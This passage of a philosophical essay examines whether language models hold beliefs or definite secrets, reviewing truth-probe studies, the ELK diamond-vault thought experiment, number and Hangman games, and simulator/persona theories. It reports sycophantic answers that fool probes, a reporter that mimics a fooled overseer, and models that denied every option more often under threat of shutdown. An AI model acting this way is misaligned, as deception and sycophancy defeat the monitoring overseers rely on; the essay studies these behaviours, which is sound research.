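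Even an accurate probe might not be reading a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing everything his uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and buys stocks according to his own. Similarly, a probe could calculate the truth from a model's activations even if the model never drew that conclusion.

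A probe may fail to find a language model's beliefs because the model has none. Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" that put words together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only predicts which words are likely to come next, and that saying it knows something is like saying Wikipedia knows where Burundi is.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's purpose doesn't determine how it works. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. Evolution favours creatures that reproduce, and some of them track the truth because it helps them reproduce. A language model could likewise track the truth because it helps predict text. This is a good answer to the argument from prediction, but it shows only that models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that in some environments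 accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all, bring little advantage, so they regard whether models have them as largely a question for experiment. They also leave open whether models represent the world in a way that could be true or false.

### Four standards and one probe

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for what an experiment should look for: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a degree, and the better it does, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. The project resembles Davidson's and Lewis's, but Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they think its behaviour provides too little evidence. For instance, you can't find out what a model believes by offering it a bet if it has no use for the winnings. Smolin and Wilder later succeeded in predicting models'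 answers, which suggests that behaviour provides more evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein think.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, provides a good candidate to test against these standards. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false claims about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and with examples of honest and dishonest answers. They trained one probe on all of these together, and the question is whether the direction it found represents belief.

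Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly right about things the model should know, just as Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right about the weather. The standard is limited to such things because a probe whose readings always matched the facts would miss the model's false beliefs. The general direction does well, with accuracies from 85 per cent on logical claims to 100 per cent on a scenario about insider trading.

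Coherence means that the readings should be consistent with one another. A model that takes "Paris is in France" to be true should take "Paris is not in France" to be false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading. The representation should also work for sentences joined by "and" or "or". Many of Ying and colleagues' examples were pairs of true and false claims, so the high accuracy is some evidence of coherence. A fuller test would reword and combine the same claims and check whether the readings stayed consistent.

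Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work on different subjects. Ying and colleagues trained probes on just one kind of claim. The probes did well on the other four kinds but failed on *sycophantic* answers, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. To collect these, the researchers asked a model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. On these answers, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true or honest example above a randomly chosen false or dishonest one.

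The general direction worked on sycophantic answers, but only after training on examples of them. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted uniformity so that an inspector could read beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the answers. Success on familiar subjects doesn't show that an inspector could do this. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception might escape even a broadly trained detector.

A representation counts as a belief only if the model itself uses it, the way a person relies on a belief. One test is to reverse the representation and see whether the model does worse at tasks that depend on that fact. If the model now treats "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, for example, it might no longer recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

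Ying and colleagues tested whether a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses such directions by pushing its activations along them while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of claim raised the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. Both effects are small, and the researchers suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. On this evidence, the general direction meets the standard of accuracy but not the standard of use, so it could help someone monitor a model even if the model doesn't rely on it.

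### Two reporters and a diamond

A probe could meet all four standards on every question that people can check and still give wrong readings on the rest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. One series might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, while the video still showed a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the AI would need to represent the trick in some way.

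The owners want to find out what the AI knows, so they train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses its internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply correct answers only for simple cases that they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would fit these answers:

- A *direct translator* finds out where the AI's own model of the vault places the diamond, and answers accordingly.
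- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that answer.

In the simple cases, the person watching is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If the owners mislabel even one case because the video misled them, training favours the human simulator, which makes the same mistake.

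Contrast-consistent search wouldn't help distinguish the model's beliefs from a sensible person's conclusions, since both are consistent. The owners could stage thefts and use them as training cases, since they would know the right answers. That would rule out a simulator of someone fooled by those tricks, but not of someone fooled only by tricks the owners haven't thought of.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also suggests training the reporter so that its activations don't help a second model predict what people will believe. A human simulator's activations should help with this, because it needs a description of how people think. But an honest reporter also needs some information about people, such as what they mean by "diamond" and "still there", so the training might penalise it too.

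This is a case of underdetermination because both reporters fit the answers in the training data, but they would answer differently after a successful theft. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a question with a plain answer, but the direct translator's job is still much like that of Quine's linguist. The AI might have no single item for the diamond, only a record of what is at each point in space. The reporter can translate that record easily enough by finding the points that contain diamond and checking whether they are in the vault. But if a thief replaced the diamond a few atoms at a time, the AI's record could be complete at every moment and still not determine when the diamond stopped being there.

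### How far truth probes generalise

Nobody can test a probe on questions without known answers, but researchers can train it on one kind of question and test it on another. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

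Bao and colleagues concluded that the earlier failures came more from the models than from the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is generous. A more convincing result is that their probes scored an AUROC of 1 on statements about animals in the trained 8B model and only 0.50 to 0.58 in a copy with random weights. Unlike the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues used, which could match an algorithm to an untrained network, these simple probes could not reliably tell true statements from false ones in an untrained network.

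Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that whether a probe works on negated sentences also depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored nearly 1 on similar sentences but nearly 0 on negated ones, so they ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both. Layer choice can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they used the last few layers of a 60-layer model. Bao and colleagues' suggestion that older and weaker models represent truth less consistently fits those results better.

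Probes also generalized poorly to harder questions. A probe trained on claims about two cities scored only 0.57 on similar claims about five, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three.

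Adding a question to the prompt, such as "Is the following correct?", changed the direction the probes found. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. But the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic work on simple facts. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Smaller changes to the wording can also affect probes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes get worse when statements look different from a model's training text, across several types of probe and model families.

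Some of the newest work tests whether a model can recognise its own mistakes. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, collected right and wrong answers from three small models and added "True" or "False" after each one. The probe had to classify the added word as correct or incorrect. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe couldn't succeed by using other differences between them, such as length.

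After training on only one set of trivia questions, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third set about more obscure subjects. Ordinary probes that classified answers without the added word did better on the original questions in two of the three models, but worse in five of the six tests on new questions. This suggests shortcuts explain part of the earlier failures, though the two kinds of probe also read activations at different points in the text.

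These scores are well above chance but far too low for a useful lie detector. They may also measure something other than belief. If a model believes a wrong answer, a perfect belief probe should classify that answer as true, but Bhandari and colleagues would count this as an error. A probe that does well on their test may be detecting that the model is unsure.

### When a probe fails

A probe can fail because the model has no belief to find. In one of Poulis and colleagues' tests, even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on other sums of the same kind. Perhaps the model had not worked out whether the sums were correct. One could check by asking it. If its answers were also close to guesswork, there would have been no judgement for the probe to detect.

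If the model answered well, a poor probe would be the likelier explanation. Bhandari and colleagues found that small non-linear probes did better than linear ones on the original questions in all three of their models, so failing to find a single direction may only show that the information isn't stored along one. Probes can also fail because they use the wrong layer, as happened with negation, or because their training data is too narrow. Ying and colleagues' probes failed on sycophantic answers until the training data included some, which shows that there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed.

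The claims about five cities fit neither explanation very well. A probe trained on them scored 0.82, so the activations contained much of the information, but not in the place the two-city probe measured. The model may represent truth in different ways for different tasks. That would count against uniformity, which Herrmann and Levinstein adopt partly because a uniform representation is easier for people to use. It wouldn't show that the model had no beliefs. People probably check a sum and remember a capital city in different ways too, and we don't conclude that they have two kinds of belief.

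Several representations amount to several beliefs only if they conflict over the same claim. Sycophancy is a likely place to find such a conflict. Suppose a model answers B when a student asks a question and A when a professor who favours A asks it. With the professor, one direction might mark A as true and control the model's answer, while another marks B as true and controls its next calculation. More accurate probes would describe both directions better, but they wouldn't give an inspector any reason to call either one the model's real belief.

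## Does a model that says it has picked a number have one in mind?

A definite thought is easier to check for when it could be only one of a few things. If you ask a friend to think of a number from 1 to 10 and she does, she has exactly one of the ten in mind. A chatbot asked to do the same will usually say it has picked a number, and researchers have used games like this to find out whether it has.

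Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that it doesn't. Their example was twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person might pick a teapot and answer every question accordingly. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a language model doesn't pick an object, and makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones. If the other player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits, but regenerating that reply sometimes produces a different object that fits equally well. This couldn't happen if the model had settled on an object at the start.

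Shanahan and colleagues say that the remaining objects exist in *superposition*, a different sense of the word from the superposition of features in shared units. Each answer shrinks the set, but the model never commits to one object. They don't claim that the network contains a list of these objects. The conversation so far determines which objects remain, and the model may represent none of them until someone asks.

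### Chances that should add up to 1

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a numerical test in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to n and added a reply in which the model said it had. They then asked whether the number was 4, whether it was 7, and so on, putting each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

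Let P(x) be the chance that an honest player picks the number x. She says yes to a question about x only if she picked x, so the chance that she says yes to it is also P(x). She always picks exactly one number, which means that

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to n) = P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n) = 1

She doesn't have to pick every number equally often. If she picks 7 half the time and 3 the other half, she says yes to each in half the games, and the sum is still 1. But the test assumes that she picks before she hears the question and that she answers truthfully.

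Huang and colleagues tested 17 models, with 200 trials for each number from 1 to 10. For eleven models, the yes rates for the ten numbers summed to less than 0.05, so they said no almost every time. Any single "no" is plausible, because one guess out of ten is probably wrong, but a player who says no to all ten numbers is either lying or hasn't picked one. Only three models had sums close to 1: two versions of Llama 3.1 (0.98 and 1.195) and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085).

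A sum near 1 doesn't show that a model has picked a number. A player could pick nothing and instead roll a ten-sided die after each of ten questions, saying yes if it lands on 1. Her chances of saying yes would also add up to 1. GPT-4o's good result looks like luck of this kind, because the sum changed when Huang and colleagues changed how many numbers the model could choose from.

| Numbers to choose from | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
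|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for GPT-4o | 0 | 2.18 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |

If a model says it has picked a number from 1 to 3, you could make three copies of the conversation and ask one whether the number is 1, another whether it is 2, and the third whether it is 3. You could expect more than two yes answers, although at most one could be right.

Avoiding contradictions doesn't prove that a model has made a choice either. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), models played twenty questions with nouns from a list, and three Gemini 2.0 models got through 82.5 to 95.5 per cent of their games without contradicting themselves. A model can do that by checking each new answer against the old ones. In a more extreme case, Huang and colleagues used a version of a magician's number trick. The model had to think of four numbers, shuffle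 and discard them as instructed, and then name the last one left and one it had set aside earlier, which the trick guarantees will match. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got a match in all 150 trials. But the earlier replies, including the claim to have four numbers, came from a script, so R1 can only have chosen its numbers when the last question arrived.

Contradictions can have other causes. In another of Huang and colleagues' games, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. It contradicted itself in 86.5 per cent of games. When the researchers told it which object to have in mind, it still contradicted itself in 79 per cent, so most of these contradictions probably had little to do with a failure to choose an object.

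### Was there a number to forget?

The 17 models are now old, dating from 2024 and early 2025. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a few slightly newer models. The model had to pick one of ten options secretly and answer questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which option it had selected. Wherever they could, they set the temperature to 0, so that the model always gave its most probable token. GPT-4o still changed its answer on 43 per cent of turns in the version with numbers, and at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's hidden target drifted during the game.

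Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replied that there may have been no target to drift. He asked two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly, and filled in "DONE" as their reply. A standard language model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, and chance comes in only when the system picks a token. The text was the same in every run, so the activations were too, and any choice they contained would have been the same every time. But when Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen, its answers ranged over all ten, so the differences between runs arose after he asked.

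He then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the secret choice was option 8. Both models now gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and the apparent drift almost disappeared. When he let a model pick an option at random and put that option into the text, the model stuck to it about 99 per cent of the time, so these models can keep to a choice once there is one.

This is one of the few questions about a model's thoughts that the evidence settles. Before it was asked to name an option, the model had not chosen one, though it was more likely to name some than others. There is therefore no right answer to which option it had in mind, but that doesn't make its thought indeterminate, because all the facts support the same description.

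A strong preference for one option is harder to classify. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5 per cent of Huang and colleagues' trials, to 6 in 8.5 per cent, and to the other numbers almost never. You could say that it had 7 in mind and sometimes answered incorrectly, or that it had no number in mind and was biased towards 7. As with the child who says that her father is a doctor, the best answer may be that it sort of had a number in mind.

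### Hangman in several copies

In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had four models act as host. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the pattern so far, and one of these words was the revealed one. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to all the others.

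They ran 50 games under each condition. In plain chat, the model saw only the public conversation. In another, it could also see all its private reasoning from earlier turns. In a third, a separate step updated a short set of private notes after every reply.

| What the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
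| Conversation and earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Conversation and private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The notes worked about as well as the full reasoning at roughly a tenth of the length. One set included the line "Secret word" followed by "planet". Four commercial and research systems that give chatbots a long-term memory scored between 0 and 14 per cent, no better than plain chat. These systems store what is said in the conversation, which did not include the secret word.

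Private memory doesn't always help as much. Baldelli and colleagues also had the models play a patient with a hidden illness, as they might for a medical student practising diagnosis. With its earlier reasoning available, Qwen3 235B passed 82 per cent of these games, but Qwen3 32B only 16 per cent. In plain chat, no model passed more than 26 per cent, so the student would often be trying to diagnose a patient with no particular illness.

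A model sometimes has a definite word in mind while it writes one reply and a different word while it writes the next. When Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman in Google's Gemini app in November 2025, the app's summary of the model's reasoning showed it choosing GALAXY. They then asked whether the word contained an A. The model reasoned again, now with JUNGLE as the secret word, and told them that there was no A.

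GPT-OSS 120B often failed by saying yes to several words, while GPT-OSS 20B tended to say no to all of them, including the one it had just revealed in another copy. Denying every option can look like lying, and *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) counts it as deception. But the models in that study had to write down their chosen object on every turn, so they had a choice to lie about. None of the three models denied every object in the ordinary version of the game. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied every object in 42 per cent of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27 per cent, while GPT-4o never did.

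Even there, the measure doesn't quite prove that the model lied, because it counts only denials. A model could cheat by writing down a new object in each copy and then truthfully denying the one the user named. In plain Hangman, the model that denies every word has no word to lie about, although its earlier claim to have picked one was false.

### What the impossibility proof leaves open

Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a host who sees only the public conversation can't play properly. Suppose the conversation so far shows three blanks, CAT and DOG both fit, and the player guesses A. The host must say that A is the second letter if the secret is CAT, and that there is no A if it is DOG. But the host's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so its chance of giving each answer is also the same. It therefore can't be certain to answer correctly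 in both cases.

Suppose two words both fit the conversation so far but require different answers to the next guess. The host's reply probabilities depend only on the conversation and the guess, so they are the same whichever word is the secret, and the two correct replies can't both have probability 1. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that such a host can't guarantee both that the conversation leaves the secret open and that its answers always fit one fixed secret.

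This conclusion is a little too strong, because the proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. The proof doesn't apply to a host that always picks the same word after the same opening message. Suppose a model always picks "planet" when somebody writes "Let's play Hangman". It can work out the word again on every turn and answer every guess correctly, without writing it down anywhere. The player would still see only six blanks, which thousands of words fit. The proof rules out only a host without private memory that could have picked a different word after the same conversation and would still have answered correctly.

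The exception is plausible. Baldelli and colleagues note that a model that always takes its most probable token would settle on one secret for a fixed prompt, and their models strongly favoured certain words. GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet", and GPT-OSS 20B "python". If a model did return to the same word on every turn, it would be fair to say it had that word in mind. Its choice would be a standing fact about its weights and the opening message, like the tacit belief that Ronald McDonald was never president. An inspector could discover the word by copying the conversation and asking the model to reveal it.

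But the low scores for plain chat show that the models didn't play this way. GPT-4o didn't either in Luo and colleagues' game, where it switched even though it gave its most probable answer each time. A model that works from the latest state of the conversation won't necessarily return to the word it would have named at the beginning.

Training can also fix a secret in advance. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers recorded the activations of models trained to hide a particular concept while the models gave hints, refused to reveal the word or talked about something else. The secret is in such a model's weights before any conversation begins, so the argument about identical transcripts doesn't apply to it.

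### Five games with ChatGPT

A small test from November 2026 suggests that at least one current product still has the problem. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers, and a computer can list the ones that fit all the answers so far.

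In all five games, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, but its answers eventually ruled out all 27,216 possible numbers, between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685, but when Kocakir and Ugurdag guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. In four games, ChatGPT named a number when they gave up and asked for it, but that number contradicted most or all of its earlier answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten.

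Five games on one account in one day are weak evidence of how often this happens. Scoring guesses is also difficult for a language model, and a model that had a number in mind but scored badly would contradict itself too. Still, bad scoring is an unlikely explanation for the game in which the number ChatGPT named at the end was inconsistent with all eight of its answers.

A more careful host could completely hide the fact that it has no number in mind. On each turn, it could choose a random number that fitted all of its previous answers, score the guess against that number, and then forget it. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated such a host and an honest one. Games lasted 5.92 guesses on average with either host, and in theory any given game has exactly the same probability with both. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves more generally that a program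 that sees only the visible text can imitate one with a private memory by estimating what the memory is likely to contain. The work this takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of things the memory could contain.

A player therefore can't verify from the answers alone that the host had a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest that ordinary software should pick the number and publish a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess, so that the player can check at the end that the two match. This would make the game fair, but the model wouldn't see the number until the game was over, so the check would reveal nothing about what the model had in mind.

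### Choices in the activations

Activations can contain a choice before the model writes it, as long as the text already determines the choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represents possible rhymes before it starts the line that will end with one of them. But activations can't contain the result of a random draw that hasn't happened yet.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) tested whether a Qwen model's activations revealed its choice between two documents that supported different answers to the same question. A direction in the activations predicted which document the model would answer from, with an AUROC of 0.994. It still tracked the chosen document when the researchers swapped the order of the two, and it didn't simply track which document was true. But it was this accurate only just before the model gave its answer. Probes at the end of the prompt and at the start of the reply did much worse.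 The model may not have chosen by then, or its choice may have been represented somewhere the probes didn't cover.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses a model's own probabilities to find when it chooses an answer. The paper defines a model as committed once its preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, whether or not the preferred answer is correct. The result depends on how researchers word the possible answers, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't measure belief independently of wording. Shkolnikov's point about Luo and colleagues also applies here. Learning what a model would say if it had to answer now isn't quite the same as learning that it has decided.

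### Several routes in one vector

If an ordinary language model is solving a maze and writes "left", its later reasoning has to build on that word. Some experimental models can reason without writing tokens, by using their activations directly as the next input. Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model to reason this way in 2024 and reported that these activations could represent several possible next steps at once.

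Suppose that (1, 0) stands for going left and (0, 1) for going right. A model that writes a token has to choose one, but a model that passes a vector to its next step could pass (0.6, 0.5). The next step could extend both routes, and a later one could drop whichever reached a dead end. If a model works like this, both candidates are in the network. Shanahan and colleagues did not claim this about the objects in twenty questions.

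Such a model would be considering both routes, which is a definite thing to do, so it would be a mistake to ask which one it was considering. But the vector might also have another reading, just as the stormy activation could be read as rain plus wind using one dictionary and as a storm using another. (0.6, 0.5) might mean "straight ahead" instead of "left and right, with slightly more weight on left". An inspector could look at what the model does next. If it works out where each turning leads and later discards one of them, the reading with two routes is much better. If nothing in its later steps treats left and right separately, there is little reason to say that it had two routes in mind.

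Models that write tokens show less sign of this. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a language model represents the consequences of each of two actions before it picks one. A decoder could read the model's choice and the consequences of that choice, but it found no additional sign of the other action's consequences. This was an exploratory result from one kind of decoder, so the model could have represented the other consequences in a form that the decoder missed.

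Vectors can also serve as a memory. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this kind of model, describes systems whose stored vectors last after the text of the conversation is gone. Shkolnikov's argument wouldn't work for these systems, because two runs could have the same visible text but different stored vectors, one for 3 and the other for 7. Each run would then have a definite number in mind. The inspector would have to read it from the vectors, which is much harder than reading a note that says "planet".

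### What the software keeps

Qwen3 235B had the same weights in all of Baldelli and colleagues' games, with or without the notes. Whether it had a particular word in mind depended largely on what engineers had chosen to store between turns.

An inspector who wants to know whether a chatbot has a definite secret should therefore find out what the product keeps between replies before examining any activations. This varies even between products that use the same model. Many products discard a model's private reasoning after each reply. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep it by default, and that OpenAI lets developers keep it. Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes its choice there and refers back to it.

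The same goes for longer-lasting intentions. After several hours on a task, an AI agent might say it decided that morning to leave the customer database alone. If the decision is in its notes, or if the model would reach it again from the instructions it can still see, the agent still has something to act on. If the decision was only in reasoning that the software has since deleted, the agent may have had a definite intention that morning and have none now.

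## Whose thoughts are they if one network plays many characters?

A chatbot that hosts Hangman plays only one part. Suppose you now ask it to play Gordon, a retired pilot who is convinced the Earth is flat, and it writes, "I flew for thirty years and never saw a curve. The Earth is flat." An inspector who wants to record what the system believes about the Earth's shape has several possible believers to choose from.

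| Possible believer | Belief about the Earth | Reason for saying so |
|---|---|---|
| The network | It is round, and Gordon thinks it is flat | Its activations may separate true claims from false ones whoever is speaking |
| Gordon | It is flat | This fits everything he says |
| The Assistant, the chatbot's usual character | It is round | It is playing Gordon because you asked, and will say so if you tell it to stop |
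| The conversation as a whole | It is round, with some pretending in the middle | The record includes your request as well as Gordon's speech |

Some philosophers would cross out one or two of these rows, and a few would cross out all of them.

### The simulator and its characters

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, and nobody says that the laws got the failing student's questions wrong. Similarly, a network applies one rule for continuing text, and the text can contain a good student, a bad one, or both in the same scene. janus called the network the *simulator* and the things that appear in its text *simulacra*, and thought that goals and opinions usually belong to the simulacra.

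*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) points out that training text came from writers who had beliefs and desires and wrote accordingly. A network that only predicts text will therefore make better guesses about the next line if it can infer from a passage what the writer believes. Andreas suggests that parts of a model's state might encode the writer's beliefs and desires. On his account, a belief is a part that carries a lot of information about what the writer has observed, and a desire is a part that carries information about what the writer does but not about what they have observed. A model could encode Gordon's belief in this sense without sharing it, as a novelist can with a character's belief.

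janus argued against treating the network as an agent whose only interest is in playing roles. Such an agent would be expected to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, and to resist being switched off. GPT-3's training encouraged neither, because GPT-3 only had to predict existing text, and the text it generated had no effect on its training. This is a good argument about GPT-3, but it doesn't cover most current chatbots, because companies now also have their models generate text during training and reward some of the results. The comparison with physics has limits too, as janus acknowledged. A network's weights store particular facts, such as the capital of France, that aren't part of the laws of physics.

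Shanahan and colleagues turned the idea into an account of chatbots as role-players. They compare a chatbot to an improviser who starts with no fixed part. Many characters fit the first few lines of a conversation, and each further line rules some out, just as each answer rules out objects in their game of twenty questions. In their view, the simulator itself has no beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions". When a user tricks a chatbot into making threats, the user has found another character, not the network's true voice.

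The hardest case for Shanahan and colleagues is an honest mistake. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say that France are the champions. A person who said this would have an out-of-date belief. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. But every well-informed character the network plays will make the same mistake, because the network has no information about the 2022 final. It therefore seems natural to attribute the error to the network rather than to any one character.

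*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes a similar distinction about novels. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may believe it too. Gordon's error is the first kind, and the World Cup error is the second.

### The network as thinker

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that large language models satisfy key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. If they are right, a network can have states that are about the Earth. This alone would not show that those states amount to the beliefs of a single thinker.

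Shanahan has doubted that a simple chatbot can have beliefs, because it can't check anything, such as whether the pot on your stove is full of water. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he allows that the word "belief" needs less caution as engineers add cameras, web access and the ability to run code. He says the same of goals and intentions, to a degree, in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). Many chatbots now have such tools. But looking at the pot takes the whole system, including the camera, so this argument supports attributing beliefs to that system more than to the network on its own.

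Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also deny that the network is the thinker. They argue that nothing like a mind appears when nobody asks for a character, contrary to the picture of a chatbot as a *shoggoth*, an alien creature that holds up a friendly mask for its own reasons. They rely on an observation by Marks and colleagues, who gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting that marks a user's message. The model continued with several lines of file data, as if the request had come from the middle of a programming document. An alien with its own plans would presumably have done something other than continue the document.

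Marks and colleagues report another experiment that is harder to reconcile with this. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off just before the user announces the result, so the next word is the user's, not the Assistant's. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

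They repeated this by pairing each of five tasks the model liked with each of five it disliked, then swapping heads and tails, which made 50 versions. The finished model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it liked. Before its training as an assistant, the same model usually gave each result about a 50 per cent chance.

Some of the Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, it may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character it portrays. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which explanation is right. It does show that this network, unlike the laws of physics, is no longer neutral about what happens to its characters.

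Keeling and Street's argument is also mostly about personality. A network could lack any personality of its own and still have a stable view about who won the World Cup.

### One conversation, ten data centres

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that there is no lasting character either. Keeling and Street quote his example of a conversation with ten exchanges, where a different copy of the model, in a different data centre, might handle each one. Many models also send different inputs through different sub-networks. Only the written record connects one reply to the next. Birch compares this to a doctor who takes over a patient with the previous doctor's notes but doesn't inherit that doctor's mind. He thinks that users imagine the lasting companion themselves, much as people who watch an animation of moving triangles see creatures with intentions.

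*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) gives a related account, on which talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe. In the game, it can be true that Gordon thinks the Earth is flat even though nobody has that thought, just as a tree stump can be a bear.

Keeling and Street answer that the two doctors have different memories and habits, whereas two copies of a model have the same ones. Given the same transcript, the copy in Virginia is disposed to continue it exactly as the copy in Vancouver would have. This answer works less well for products that send easy questions to a smaller model. Keeling and Street think a close resemblance is enough, and mention the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, who is a series of men with the same name and manner.

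Birch's point about sub-networks is weaker than his point about data centres. In models of this kind, the route normally gets selected again for every token, so even one sentence generated on one machine uses many routes. If a change of route ended one thinker and began another, the thinker behind Gordon could change in the middle of a word. Birch might accept that, since he allows that mental states could exist within a single step of processing, but then the number of data centres wouldn't matter.

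According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, Chalmers also answers the point about data centres by comparing the chatbot to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, a virtual object that persists while you shop. Machines all over the world run the cart, yet nobody concludes that it doesn't exist. This shows that something real can be spread over many machines. But a cart doesn't have to remember or intend anything, and Birch doubted whether one mental state leads to another in the right way.

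The guessing games suggest that this varies from thought to thought, because a secret word usually lasted from one reply to the next only when the software kept the model's notes or reasoning. Birch is right about thoughts that disappear when the software deletes that reasoning, but his argument is weaker for an opinion in the transcript, because every copy of the model will read it and act on it.

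### Volleyballs and bards

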